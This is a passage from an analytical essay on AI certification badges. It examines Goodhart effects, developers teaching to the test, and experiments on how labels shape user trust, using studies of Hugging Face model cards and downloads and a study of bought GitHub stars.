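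*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart meant. The second objection is relevant to badges because sceptics worry mainly about how developers respond to a badge, whereas the regressional kind comes from random error, which would make high scorers look better than they are even if nobody cared about the score.

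Chasing a score can merely stop helping, or it can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that which one happens can depend on how large the errors in the score get. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are common enough compared with very high quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. For example, if 1,000 models have scores that are off by two or three points, and ten more gain thirty points because their training data happened to include the test questions, those ten could fill the top of the ranking even if they are mediocre.

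### Work that the test doesn't measure

Rewarding a measured result can make a product worse even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

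In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how hard the worker finds the job depends on the total effort. The worker doesn't mind working up to a point, so a fixed wage still buys some effort, which the worker will divide as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, only effort on that task earns extra money, so the worker moves all effort there. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can check the date but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail.

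Larkfield, Heron's developer, could face the same problem. Its safety team divides the week between single English prompts, which the badge's test measures, and long German conversations, which it doesn't. A valuable badge acts like a bonus for work on the English prompts. If the team shifts its effort to them, Heron earns a better grade without cheating but gives the clinic's patients worse answers.

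The conclusion changes when work on one task makes the other easier. If the employer can measure one task without error and the other not at all, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Let *B*₁ be 1, *B*₂ be 2 and *C*₂₂ be 1. If the tasks compete for the same engineers, so that *C*₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 0. If better training data for English prompts also improves German conversations, so that *C*₁₂ is −0.5, the best reward is 2, twice the direct value of the measured work.

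The theory applies only partly to badges. An employer can decide to pay a flat wage, but nobody can stop thousands of buyers from rewarding what they can see. The argument for a flat wage also assumes the worker would do some unmeasured work for no extra pay. If a developer would neglect long conversations anyway, a badge can't draw effort away from them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Larkfield could do this by giving long conversations to a separate team with its own budget.

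### A pass mark of 80

A pass mark adds its own distortions. Suppose a badge requires a score of 80 and is worth 15 to any developer that earns it. A developer can add a point to its score by making the model safer, which costs 3, or by tuning the model to the test, which costs 1. Before any tuning, each model's score equals its real safety.

| Starting score | Cost of passing by tuning | Cost of passing by improving | What the developer does | Final score | Real safety |
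|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | Nothing, because either way costs more than 15 | 60 | 60 |
| 76 | 4 | 12 | Tunes | 80 | 76 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because it already passes | 90 | 90 |

The developer at 76 tunes its model because tuning leaves a profit of 11, while improving the model leaves a profit of 3. If tuning had been impossible, it would have improved the model, because improving costs 12 and the badge is worth 15. The developer at 90 gets the same badge as the tuned model, so its ten points above the threshold earn it nothing. It could save money by letting safety slip to 80, if customers, courts and its own staff accepted that.

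Chicago's schools showed a similar pattern after reforms in 1996 and 2002 held them to proficiency standards. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged. Evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. Their findings match the example in who responds to a pass mark, but don't establish how much of the gain in the middle was learning rather than coaching for the test.

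### Hidden items, grades and retests

If a certifier keeps test items secret, tuning works only on the part of the test that a developer can anticipate. If the developer can anticipate half, each point gained by tuning costs 2, and the developer at 76 still prefers to tune because tuning costs 8 in total and improving the model costs 12. If it can anticipate only a quarter, each point costs 4 and the total rises to 16, so the developer improves its model instead. The two options cost the same, 3 a point, when the developer can anticipate a third of the test. Hiding half of the items may therefore not change what this developer does.

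Secrecy can also discourage weaker developers. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to speed traps. Lazear argues that when there are few police, it is better to tell drivers where the police are, because then at least nobody will speed on those roads. When police are plentiful or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey everywhere.

To apply this to models, suppose there are ten hazards, the test covers four, and a model passes only if its developer has fixed all four. The badge is again worth 15. Each fix costs a small developer 3 and a large one 1. If the certifier announces the four hazards, both developers fix only those. If it keeps them secret, the large developer fixes all ten at a total cost of 10. The small developer fixes none, because it would have to spend 30 to be sure of passing, which is more than the badge is worth. Secrecy therefore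 raises the total number of fixes from eight to ten, but the small developer's users go from four fixes to none.

Graded labels give the developers scoring 60 and 90 a reason to act. Suppose the grade changes every five points and each step up is worth 6. On a published test, the developers at 60 and 90 can each tune their way up a grade at a cost of 5, and the developer at 76 can do it for 4. All three tune rather than improve, because improving would cost them 12 or 15. If the certifier then hides three quarters of the items, tuning is no longer worthwhile, but neither is improving unless buyers value a single step at 12 or more. Grades spread the reward over more developers but make each step worth less. They still limit the damage from tuning, because the developer at 76 rises by only one grade and no longer shares a badge with the developer at 90.

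C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends using as many performance categories as possible and giving more credit for growth than for current level. Credit for growth would reward a developer that raised its score from 60 to 70, but a developer could also gain by starting with a low score.

Retesting makes tuning risky. Suppose the certifier may later retest with fresh items, on which the tuned model falls back to 76. A developer who is caught loses 20, which is the badge's value of 15 plus 5 in reputation. If the chance of a retest is *p*, the expected profit is 11 − 20*p* from tuning and 3 from improving, so improving is better once *p* is above 40%. If the loss is 40, improving is better once *p* is above 20%. Retests can expose false scores in practice. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), a summary of an economics working paper, reports that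 scores in classrooms an algorithm had flagged for likely cheating fell by more than a full grade equivalent on a closely monitored retest.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes authorising high-risk AI systems through several separate gates, so that high accuracy couldn't make up for poor control. Developers would also have to support every score with logs and other evidence. Separate gates would measure more of a model's qualities, which partly answers Holmstrom and Milgrom, but developers would still have reason to neglect whatever the gates don't measure.

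### Valid proofs and misplaced trust

Outsiders often can't inspect a model because its developer treats it as a trade secret. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues called for verifiable claims, and a growing body of research examines how to check a claim without full access to the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes one design, in which an auditor studies a model inside secure hardware. The hardware then produces a certificate of what the auditor evaluated, and the certificate goes into a public register. All the computation has to run on that hardware, which adds considerable overhead, so the design is practical only for a few critical systems. Other designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model.

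Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that both of the sceptics' objections apply even to a badge backed by such a proof. They examine the assumptions researchers make when they turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can check, and conclude that existing approaches commit systematic fallacies. They argue that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that people end up trusting the process when they shouldn't. They want to rebuild verification rather than abandon it, with help from other disciplines and with non-technical checks alongside the technical ones.

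Suppose Larkfield proves that Heron answers men and women equally well on 5,000 test questions. The proof can be valid even if Larkfield chose the questions or the clinic's patients ask different ones. Researchers who build these tools have acknowledged such gaps. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* notes that some earlier methods certify fairness on a fixed set of data, so they can't guarantee it if the data changes or the provider acts in bad faith. It proposes checking the data a service receives in use. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) find that earlier schemes either miss ways for dishonest providers to pass or require continuous auditing with real users, and they offer a framework meant to avoid both problems.

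Better cryptography may close loopholes like these, but it can't ensure that what a developer proves is relevant. If a journalist asks whether Heron is safe for patients and Larkfield has no evidence, the journalist learns something from its failure to answer. But if Larkfield has a proof of something else, it can cite that instead, and the journalist may need a cryptographer to explain why it doesn't answer the question. A demand for verifiable claims can therefore make a developer harder to hold to account.

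### Compared with no label

Defenders of badges reply that badges should be compared with having no label, rather than with a perfect one. Without badges, a clinic would choose by brand, price, download counts and the charts in a developer's launch announcement. Those cues are also narrow, easy to inflate and reassuring. Buyers who read the whole model card carefully may be rare, so a sceptic who compares a badge with that kind of reading may be assuming an unusual buyer.

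Defenders also argue that a test can bring net improvement despite some gaming. Carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have all gamed tests, but a test that some of them game may still push others to improve. Manheim and Garrabrant say that, in one of the causal cases they describe, a weaker link between measure and goal doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse than it would be without optimisation. Lazear reports a similar argument that pupils who learn only the tested material still know more than pupils who learn nothing.

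Suppose ten developers have models that all score 76 on safety. If eight tune their models to the test and two improve theirs by four points, average safety rises to 76.8. The badge overstates the safety of eight models, but none is less safe than before. If the eight instead pay for tuning out of their safety budgets, each diverts 4 that would have bought one and a third points of safety, and the average ends up about a quarter of a point lower than without the badge. At these costs, the badge does net good only if more than one developer in four improves its model. If the money for tuning comes out of marketing, the badge does net good as long as at least one developer improves its model.

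Evidence that developers tune their models to a badge's test doesn't show that the badge has done harm. To show harm, researchers would have to measure the parts of safety that the test leaves out and estimate whether they would have been better without the badge.

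## Whether people trust and use labelled AI differently

Supporters of badges expect them to help users choose better AI systems, while sceptics expect users to trust any system that has one. Both assume that labels influence users. Experiments therefore need to test whether people respond to labels and, if so, whether they choose better systems as a result. Most studies so far have tested only the first question, by showing people an invented product with or without a label and asking how much they trust it and whether they would use it. In one experiment, people had to choose between good and bad AI systems and earned money for correct answers.

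### Ratings with and without a label

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval), and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services that pass an audit on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same two systems again after being told that both had earned the label.

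| Use of AI | Rating | Before the label | After the label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| High stakes | Willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes | Trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes | Willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

The gains were larger for high-stakes uses, though those ratings started lower and so had more room to rise. People still trusted labelled AI for a diagnosis or a loan less than they trusted unlabelled AI for choosing music or a route.

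Everyone in the survey rated the systems before and after seeing a label, and no control group rated them twice without seeing one. Some of the gain may come from people guessing which way their answers were expected to move when they were asked the same question again straight after reading about a quality mark. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting the sample but had no part in designing or analysing the study.

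*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments without this weakness, in which only some participants saw a label. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" on a seven-point scale.

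The researchers recruited 128 participants for the first experiment through social media and direct messages. They recruited 232 in the same way for the second, which added a more detailed label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. For the third, they recruited 846 people to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some of them judged a low-stakes music recommender rather than MyJob.

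| Experiment | People | Label | Gain in intended use, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hiring | 128 | Simple | 1.10 |
| 2, hiring | 232 across three groups | Simple | 2.21 |
| 2, hiring | 232 across three groups | Detailed | 2.46 |
| 3, music | 846 across all groups | Detailed | 0.55 |
| 3, hiring | 846 across all groups | Detailed | 0.72 |

The last figure is 0.17 higher than the estimate for music, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger gains when the stakes were higher, so the two studies' findings conflict on whether stakes matter.

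The design of the third experiment doesn't explain why its effect was so much smaller. Hiring was one of its scenarios, and it used the detailed label that had done best before. Its control group also read that the system "has not received a certification label", which should, if anything, have put them off and widened the gap. But its participants were British and had an average age of 47, while those in the first two experiments had an average age of 28, mostly lived in Germany and included many students. De Almeida and colleagues say labels may have more effect on people who are comfortable with AI, but the British participants rated their understanding of AI about as highly as the others did.

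The change of population can't be the whole explanation, because the simple label had twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, even though both used the same scenario and recruited people the same way. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.61 to 1.59 and 1.93 to 2.48, don't overlap. Evidently, something the researchers didn't measure can change the result by a full point.

The third experiment is probably the best guide, since it was the largest and its participants were closest to a general population. Across both scenarios, average intended use rose from 3.40 (slightly unwilling) to 4.04 (neutral), about a tenth of the scale. The gains in Switzerland were similar or slightly smaller.

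In all three experiments, the label's effect on intended use disappeared when De Almeida and colleagues controlled for trust. They conclude that labels increase use by increasing trust. But participants answered the questions about trust and use in one sitting, so a general liking for the labelled system could have raised both answers and produced much the same data.

These effects may also be larger than those of a badge on a real model card. Participants knew almost nothing about the invented systems beyond the label and a short description. On a model hub, people can also see who made a model and how many others have downloaded it, and they can often try it. No one in these studies went on to use any of the systems. Job applicants rarely get to choose which hiring system a company uses, so even sincere answers about MyJob may be a poor guide to what people do when they have a choice.

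### Trust in the issuer

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

The issuer's reputation could explain why the studies disagree, because the labels that raised trust came from reputable issuers. The British participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. The Swiss label also came from a nonprofit foundation and involved outside auditors. But neither study compared issuers, so this explanation is untested. People who trust an issuer may also be more trusting in general, in which case a more reputable issuer would not necessarily persuade everyone else.

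The Swiss survey asked who should award such a label. About 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In 12 interviews before the survey, participants also stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies whose products they judge.

Few of the marks on today's model cards would satisfy these people, since most come from a company, an industry consortium or the developers themselves. A clinic that checked who issued the five marks on Heron, Larkfield's invented chat model, might discount most of them. But a small badge often doesn't make clear who awarded it or how that body is related to the developer. If trust in the issuer matters as much as Wischnewski and colleagues' result suggests, the same badge could affect a user who knows the issuer quite differently from one who doesn't.

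Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants wanted verification of an AI system more than anything else, but understood verification seals the least. The users most attracted to the word "verified" may therefore be the most likely to misunderstand marks such as Hugging Face's "verified" badge, which confirms where a test ran and not that the model is good.

### How much people read into a label

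According to the reassurance argument, users mistake a narrow claim for a broad one and then stop checking. The Swiss interviews give some support to the first part. Eleven of the 12 participants said the label's definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction", a criterion that includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. Some participants worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the larger survey, 81% of respondents preferred AI with a label, although only 55% agreed this label addressed their concerns about AI.

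De Almeida and colleagues measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent, and affective trust, the belief that it means well and has integrity. One statement about affective trust was "MyJob cares about my well-being." The researchers expected a certificate to raise mainly cognitive trust. In the third experiment, however, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.77 points and affective trust by 0.99, a difference small enough to be chance. Affective trust rose even though a panel of experts, which can check how a company handles job applications, can hardly certify that the software cares about applicants.

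However, the label in these experiments was for "trustworthy AI", which is already a broad claim, and participants may have taken it literally. The results therefore don't show that people read more into a narrow badge than it certifies. A more direct test would be to show people a badge for one property, such as safe answers to single English prompts, and ask what else they believed about the model.

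In the second experiment, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple one, and affective trust by 0.41 points more. De Almeida and colleagues take this as a reason to put comprehensive information on labels. But the extra text only named principles and gave no evidence that MyJob followed them. A developer could presumably get some of the same increase in trust by listing more principles. A label showing test results might have served users better, but the experiment didn't include one.

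A similar doubt applies to two experiments that used labels with several levels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) told 100 people in Germany and Austria that a traffic-light label showed how well a product met seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer deliberately didn't explain where the thresholds lay or how the criteria combined into a single colour. Participants still gave higher ratings for trust, acceptance and intended use as the colour went from red to yellow to green, and would pay more for a product with a better label. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted green products more and red products less than other participants did, even though they hadn't been told how the colour was decided either. Pfeuffer treats this last result with caution, because ratings of red products may have been too close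 to the bottom of the scale to show differences.

The Swiss survey and the experiments by Pfeuffer and by de Almeida and colleagues can't show whether a label makes people check less, because they gave participants no product to test.

The label in Pfeuffer's experiment had no effect on how people rated the brand. Participants later rated the logos shown with red-labelled products no lower than those shown with green-labelled ones. Each logo had appeared with a product only once, so repeated exposure might still produce an effect. If it doesn't, a poor grade would reduce sales of one model without hurting the developer's reputation, which would weaken the pressure to improve.

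Heron's card carries several different certification marks, but none of these experiments tested a product labelled that way. One Swiss interviewee compared AI labels with those on organic food, which had become so numerous that consumers could hardly sort them. Users who see five marks on a card might ignore them all, or they might count them and conclude that five marks are better than one.

### What people make of a missing label

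A pass/fail badge leaves users to work out what its absence means, so Scharowski and colleagues conclude that certification labels are better at showing that a system is trustworthy than at showing that it isn't.

In the first experiment in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated smart fridges and voice assistants without labels, then rated them again with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the level went up. The unlabelled products had received about the same ratings as those with an intermediate label, which suggests that people assume an intermediate level when there is no label.

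Participants gave those first ratings before they had seen any labels, so they may have chosen the middle of the scale because they lacked information. The 2026 experiment dealt with this by mixing unlabelled products with red, yellow and green ones. People who had just learned about the labels still rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. Unlabelled products averaged about 2.5 out of 5 for trust and about 2.6 out of 7 for intended use, both below the midpoint, so participants weren't just choosing the middle of the scale.

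This makes unravelling less likely, because unravelling requires buyers to treat a missing label as a bad sign. Suppose labels are voluntary and cost a little. A developer whose model would get a red label is better off without one, because users will treat the model as yellow. A developer with a yellow model gains nothing from the label and won't pay for it. Only developers with green models have a reason to take part. Users would therefore see almost nothing except green labels, and the three-level scheme would work much like an ordinary badge. The unlabelled models would be a mixture of yellow and red, so users would overrate them on average.

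In Grossman's and Milgrom's theory, buyers know that a seller has information and is holding it back, but Pfeuffer's participants couldn't know whether anyone had assessed an unlabelled fridge. They also never used the products, so they couldn't discover that unlabelled ones tended to be worse. The study therefore shows what people assume at first, but doesn't test whether they would correct that assumption in a real market after some bad experiences. Pfeuffer thinks the risk is serious enough to call for compulsory labels with several levels.

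In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues found that people rate an unlabelled system lower when they have just seen a labelled one. Each participant judged two systems in turn, such as one for job applications and one for university admissions. The first system had a label for some participants but not for others, and the second never had one. All participants read that certification labels exist and that each unlabelled system had not received one.

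Participants who had seen a label on the first system rated their intended use of the second, unlabelled system at 3.03 on average, compared with 3.32 among those who hadn't. The label therefore lowered intended use of the second system by a little under half as much as it had raised intended use of the first. Participants who had seen the label also had 0.30 points less cognitive trust in the second system. Their affective trust was only 0.13 points lower, which could be chance.

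A voluntary scheme can put some pressure on developers who stay out of it, but it can't ensure that the pressure falls on the right ones. A small developer with a safe model and no money for an audit would lose as much trust as a developer hiding a bad result. De Almeida and colleagues warn that the harm would be greater if certification were slow or biased.

The penalty also depended on a sentence about certification that most model cards don't have. A missing badge normally leaves only a blank space. A hub could print such a sentence, just as it could print "no result submitted" beside a missing score. But because both groups in the experiment read the sentence, the results don't show how much of the distrust it caused. Comparing cards that differ only in whether they have the sentence or a blank space would show whether a hub can make users more suspicious of a missing badge by printing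 it.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

Higher trust is an improvement only if the labelled systems deserve it. The ratings studies couldn't test this because the systems in them didn't exist. Erlei and colleagues designed an experiment in which quality mattered, based on Akerlof's used-car market but with AI systems instead of cars.

In the experiment, 330 people recruited online each made 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and were given a new set of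 ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Each of the three markets had ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. In each market, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw an accuracy score. All the good systems scored about 90%, as did a third of the bad ones, and the rest scored about 65%. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, but a high score, like a badge on a model card, only made a good system more likely. A last group of 30 people, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system for certain.

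| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers out of ten when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The middle columns follow from the study's design, and the last column converts the extra coins people earned into correct answers. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, then, the market was worth using only with the scores.

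People who saw scores did better because they chose better systems, not because they used AI more. People without scores picked bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random, while those with scores did so significantly less often in all three markets. The scores had no significant effect on how many decisions people handed over to AI. Across both groups, people handed over 60% of decisions when there were three bad systems, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine.

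In the ratings studies, labels made people more willing to use AI. The results may differ because those participants judged a single labelled product, while people here could compare ten. Someone who has already decided to use an AI system can use a label to choose which one. For supporters of badges, this result is more useful than the ratings, because it is the first direct evidence that a label can lead people to better AI systems. It is less encouraging for companies that hope a label will win over people who avoid AI.

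Participants who saw no scores learned little over 30 rounds about how many systems were bad, even though they received feedback after every decision. They overestimated the number of bad systems when it was three and underestimated it when it was six or nine. As a result, they used AI too little in the best market and too much in the worst. Defenders of badges can cite this result against the assumption that users will find out for themselves.

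The scores also didn't stop people from using AI when working alone was the better choice. With nine bad systems, even a person who always followed the scores would be right only 34% of the time, compared with the 55% expected of people working alone, but people still handed over about a third of their decisions. Users can't tell from a label that ranks the available systems whether all of them are poor. AILuminate's middle grades have a similar weakness because they compare a system with a reference system rather than a fixed standard.

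Even people who could identify the good system with certainty handed it only about 58% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time. They got three more answers right out of every ten than people in the same market who saw only names. But they earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have by handing over every decision, a loss equal to about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment didn't measure any of these. The group was small and faced only one kind of market, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that some reluctance to use AI has little to do with not knowing how good the system is, and that a better label wouldn't remove it.

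### If more bad systems had scored well

The scores in this experiment were accurate by design, and participants knew that one in three bad systems would have a high score. Users of a model hub don't know how reliable a score is or how many weak models score well. Developers can also tune a model to the test, which was not possible with Erlei and colleagues' simulated systems. The experiment therefore shows what people can do with an accurate but incomplete label.

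The same numbers can be used to calculate how much depends on that honesty. In the market with six bad systems, two of which had high scores, a person who followed the scores would be right 65% of the time. If three had high scores, that would fall to 58%, still slightly better than working alone. If four did, it would fall to 52.5%, and people would do better without the AI systems.

In the market with only three bad systems, following the scores would be worthwhile even if every system had a high score, because most are good. In the market with nine bad systems, a single one with a high score is enough to lower the success rate to 52.5%. Labels therefore have to be most accurate where bad products are most common, which is also where the most developers stand to gain from a label they don't deserve.

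These experiments give little reason to expect that users will protect themselves by relying less on AI with worse labels. Erlei and colleagues' participants adjusted too little to the number of bad systems, even with feedback after every decision. Pfeuffer's participants responded to coloured lights without knowing what the colours required. Someone choosing a model for a clinic gets slower and vaguer feedback than either group, since a patient who receives bad advice may never report it.

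## Whether badges change how developers choose and document models

Developers who build software on AI models should need badges less than the lay users in the experiments did, because they can download a model and test it on their own data. A badge could influence which models they pick, and since they also write model cards, it could lead them to write better ones to earn it. No published experiment seems to have put badges on real model cards and measured either effect. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with more detailed cards, counts of what cards contain, and badges in software and science.

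### Fuller cards and downloads

In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on the company's hub. Until then, each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Their controls were 92 similar models whose cards stayed short or missing.

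They analysed the results using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in downloads among the controls from the change among the models with new cards. Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so a rise after a new card is little evidence that the card caused it. If downloads rose by 10% among the models with new cards and by 4% among the controls, the estimated effect of the cards would be 6 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

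| Cards added in the week of | Models | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to 5.9% | +2.4% |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | 10.6% to 47.5% | No significant change |

With the new cards, downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models. Nearly all of the increase came from the smaller batch, where downloads rose by more than a quarter. The new cards made no difference in the larger batch.

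Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and a general dip in downloads would have shown up among the controls too. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so a little-used model counted as much as a heavily used one. In a batch of 16, a single model whose downloads grew fivefold would raise the average by 25 percentage points. They also don't report choosing at random which models got new cards, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They called for larger randomised studies, but none seems to have followed.

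Even a firm result would apply to cards, not badges. Some developers may have downloaded these models because the new cards explained how to load them and what input they accept, which a badge doesn't do. The experiment also didn't test whether the people who downloaded the models had made a good choice.

### What popular models have in common

Later studies have compared cards that developers wrote themselves. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models that were on Hugging Face in February 2026. Cards for the top tenth by downloads had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Of the 31 features in the study, card length was the most useful to a computer program predicting which models were popular. The two groups still overlapped considerably, and a popular model would have a longer card than an unpopular one in about 65% of random pairs.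 *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) had found a similar link between documentation and popularity among the 15,000 most popular models.

These studies can't show that longer cards attract users. A well-known laboratory may write long cards but get many downloads because of its reputation, which Wu and colleagues didn't control for. Popularity may also lead to longer cards. In *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schölzel (2024) points out that developers have more reason to explain a model once many people use it and ask about it.

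The cards of popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. One of the 31 features, closer to a badge, was whether the model's metadata reported test results in a structured form that a hub can display automatically. Popular and unpopular models hardly differed on this feature. That is weak evidence against the idea that displaying a score wins users, although the study didn't consider whether the scores were good or whether anyone had checked them.

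The amount of safety information on a model card doesn't seem to be related to the model's popularity either, at least among models that are already widely used. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted terms related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that count. The company that made the model was a much better predictor.

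Questions posted on Hugging Face also suggest that a complete model card would have been more useful than a badge to the users who asked them. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) collected 11,278 discussions in which users had asked questions about models. Most concerned technical details and troubleshooting, and 31% of the discussions got no reply. The researchers judged that a card following the standard template would have answered 42.5% of the questions they analysed. However, people who write in because something is broken are not typical of everyone choosing a model, and a developer who rejected a model because of its risks would have no reason to post.

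### Popularity and performance

Many developers choose a model by its download count, but one study found that downloads were only weakly related to performance. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. The correlation between download rank and performance was between 0.09 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers trained all the models further on the same data, as many developers would, most of the correlations became slightly negative.

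Even so, developers may be choosing well. One of the paper's examples of an overrated model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets, which were in English. The model is for German text, so people who downloaded it for German customer reviews may have made an excellent choice. Like the researchers' ranking, a badge based on one general test would not show how well a model does the specific job a developer needs it for.

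Kadasi and colleagues also make the overly strong claim that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance. The figure covers only a minority of the 500 models, because about 60% of the cards gave no score. Few cards specified the test data, so the researchers compared each reported score with the model's result on different data of a similar kind. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar text, so an honest developer could easily be among the 88%.

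The gap is still a problem for anyone who relies on the card. Reported scores averaged 0.74 out of 1, while the models averaged 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers collected as a fresh test. Part of that drop may come from the comments, since the four people who labelled them often disagreed. Hugging Face's "verified" badge would not have shown users the gap, since it confirms only the score on the developer's chosen test.

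In the same study, the completeness of a model's card had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's download rank but at most 0.23 with its performance. A badge for thorough documentation would therefore have pointed developers mostly to models that were already popular, and only slightly towards better ones. The link with popularity is much stronger than in Chae and colleagues' data, probably because this study counted every section of the card and included models that hardly anyone used.

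### Bought stars

Researchers can learn more about what influences developers by changing a mark themselves. GitHub, a code-sharing site, lets users give projects stars and shows each project's star count at the top of its page. Vendors sell fake stars for as little as ten cents each. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) bought some to test whether they influence developers.

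Researchers began with 622 Python packages newly listed in the language's public index in April 2023. They chose 100 at random and asked acquaintances to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each. The median package gained about 20 stars from acquaintances alone and 69 with the bought stars included. Over the following months, the researchers detected no more downloads for the starred packages than for the others.

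In a second experiment, the researchers inflated download counts. They chose 4,814 of 23,916 packages at random and had a script download each one 100 times. This did not lead to more downloads by other people. The result is fairly precise for a typical package but not for the average, which a few hugely popular packages dominate. In a preprint of the same work, Shen and Sood (2026) calculate that an increase of up to 73% in average downloads would still fit the data.

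Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. A bad package can break a developer's own product, so developers have good reason to look at the code and its history. They may also know that stars are cheap to fake. In Spence's terms, a signal that good and bad sellers can buy at the same price carries no information. The finding is therefore evidence mainly against badges that anyone can paste into a card. A badge that a strict certifier withholds from weak models might still influence developers, and so might stars in the thousands, which the researchers chose not to test on ethical grounds.

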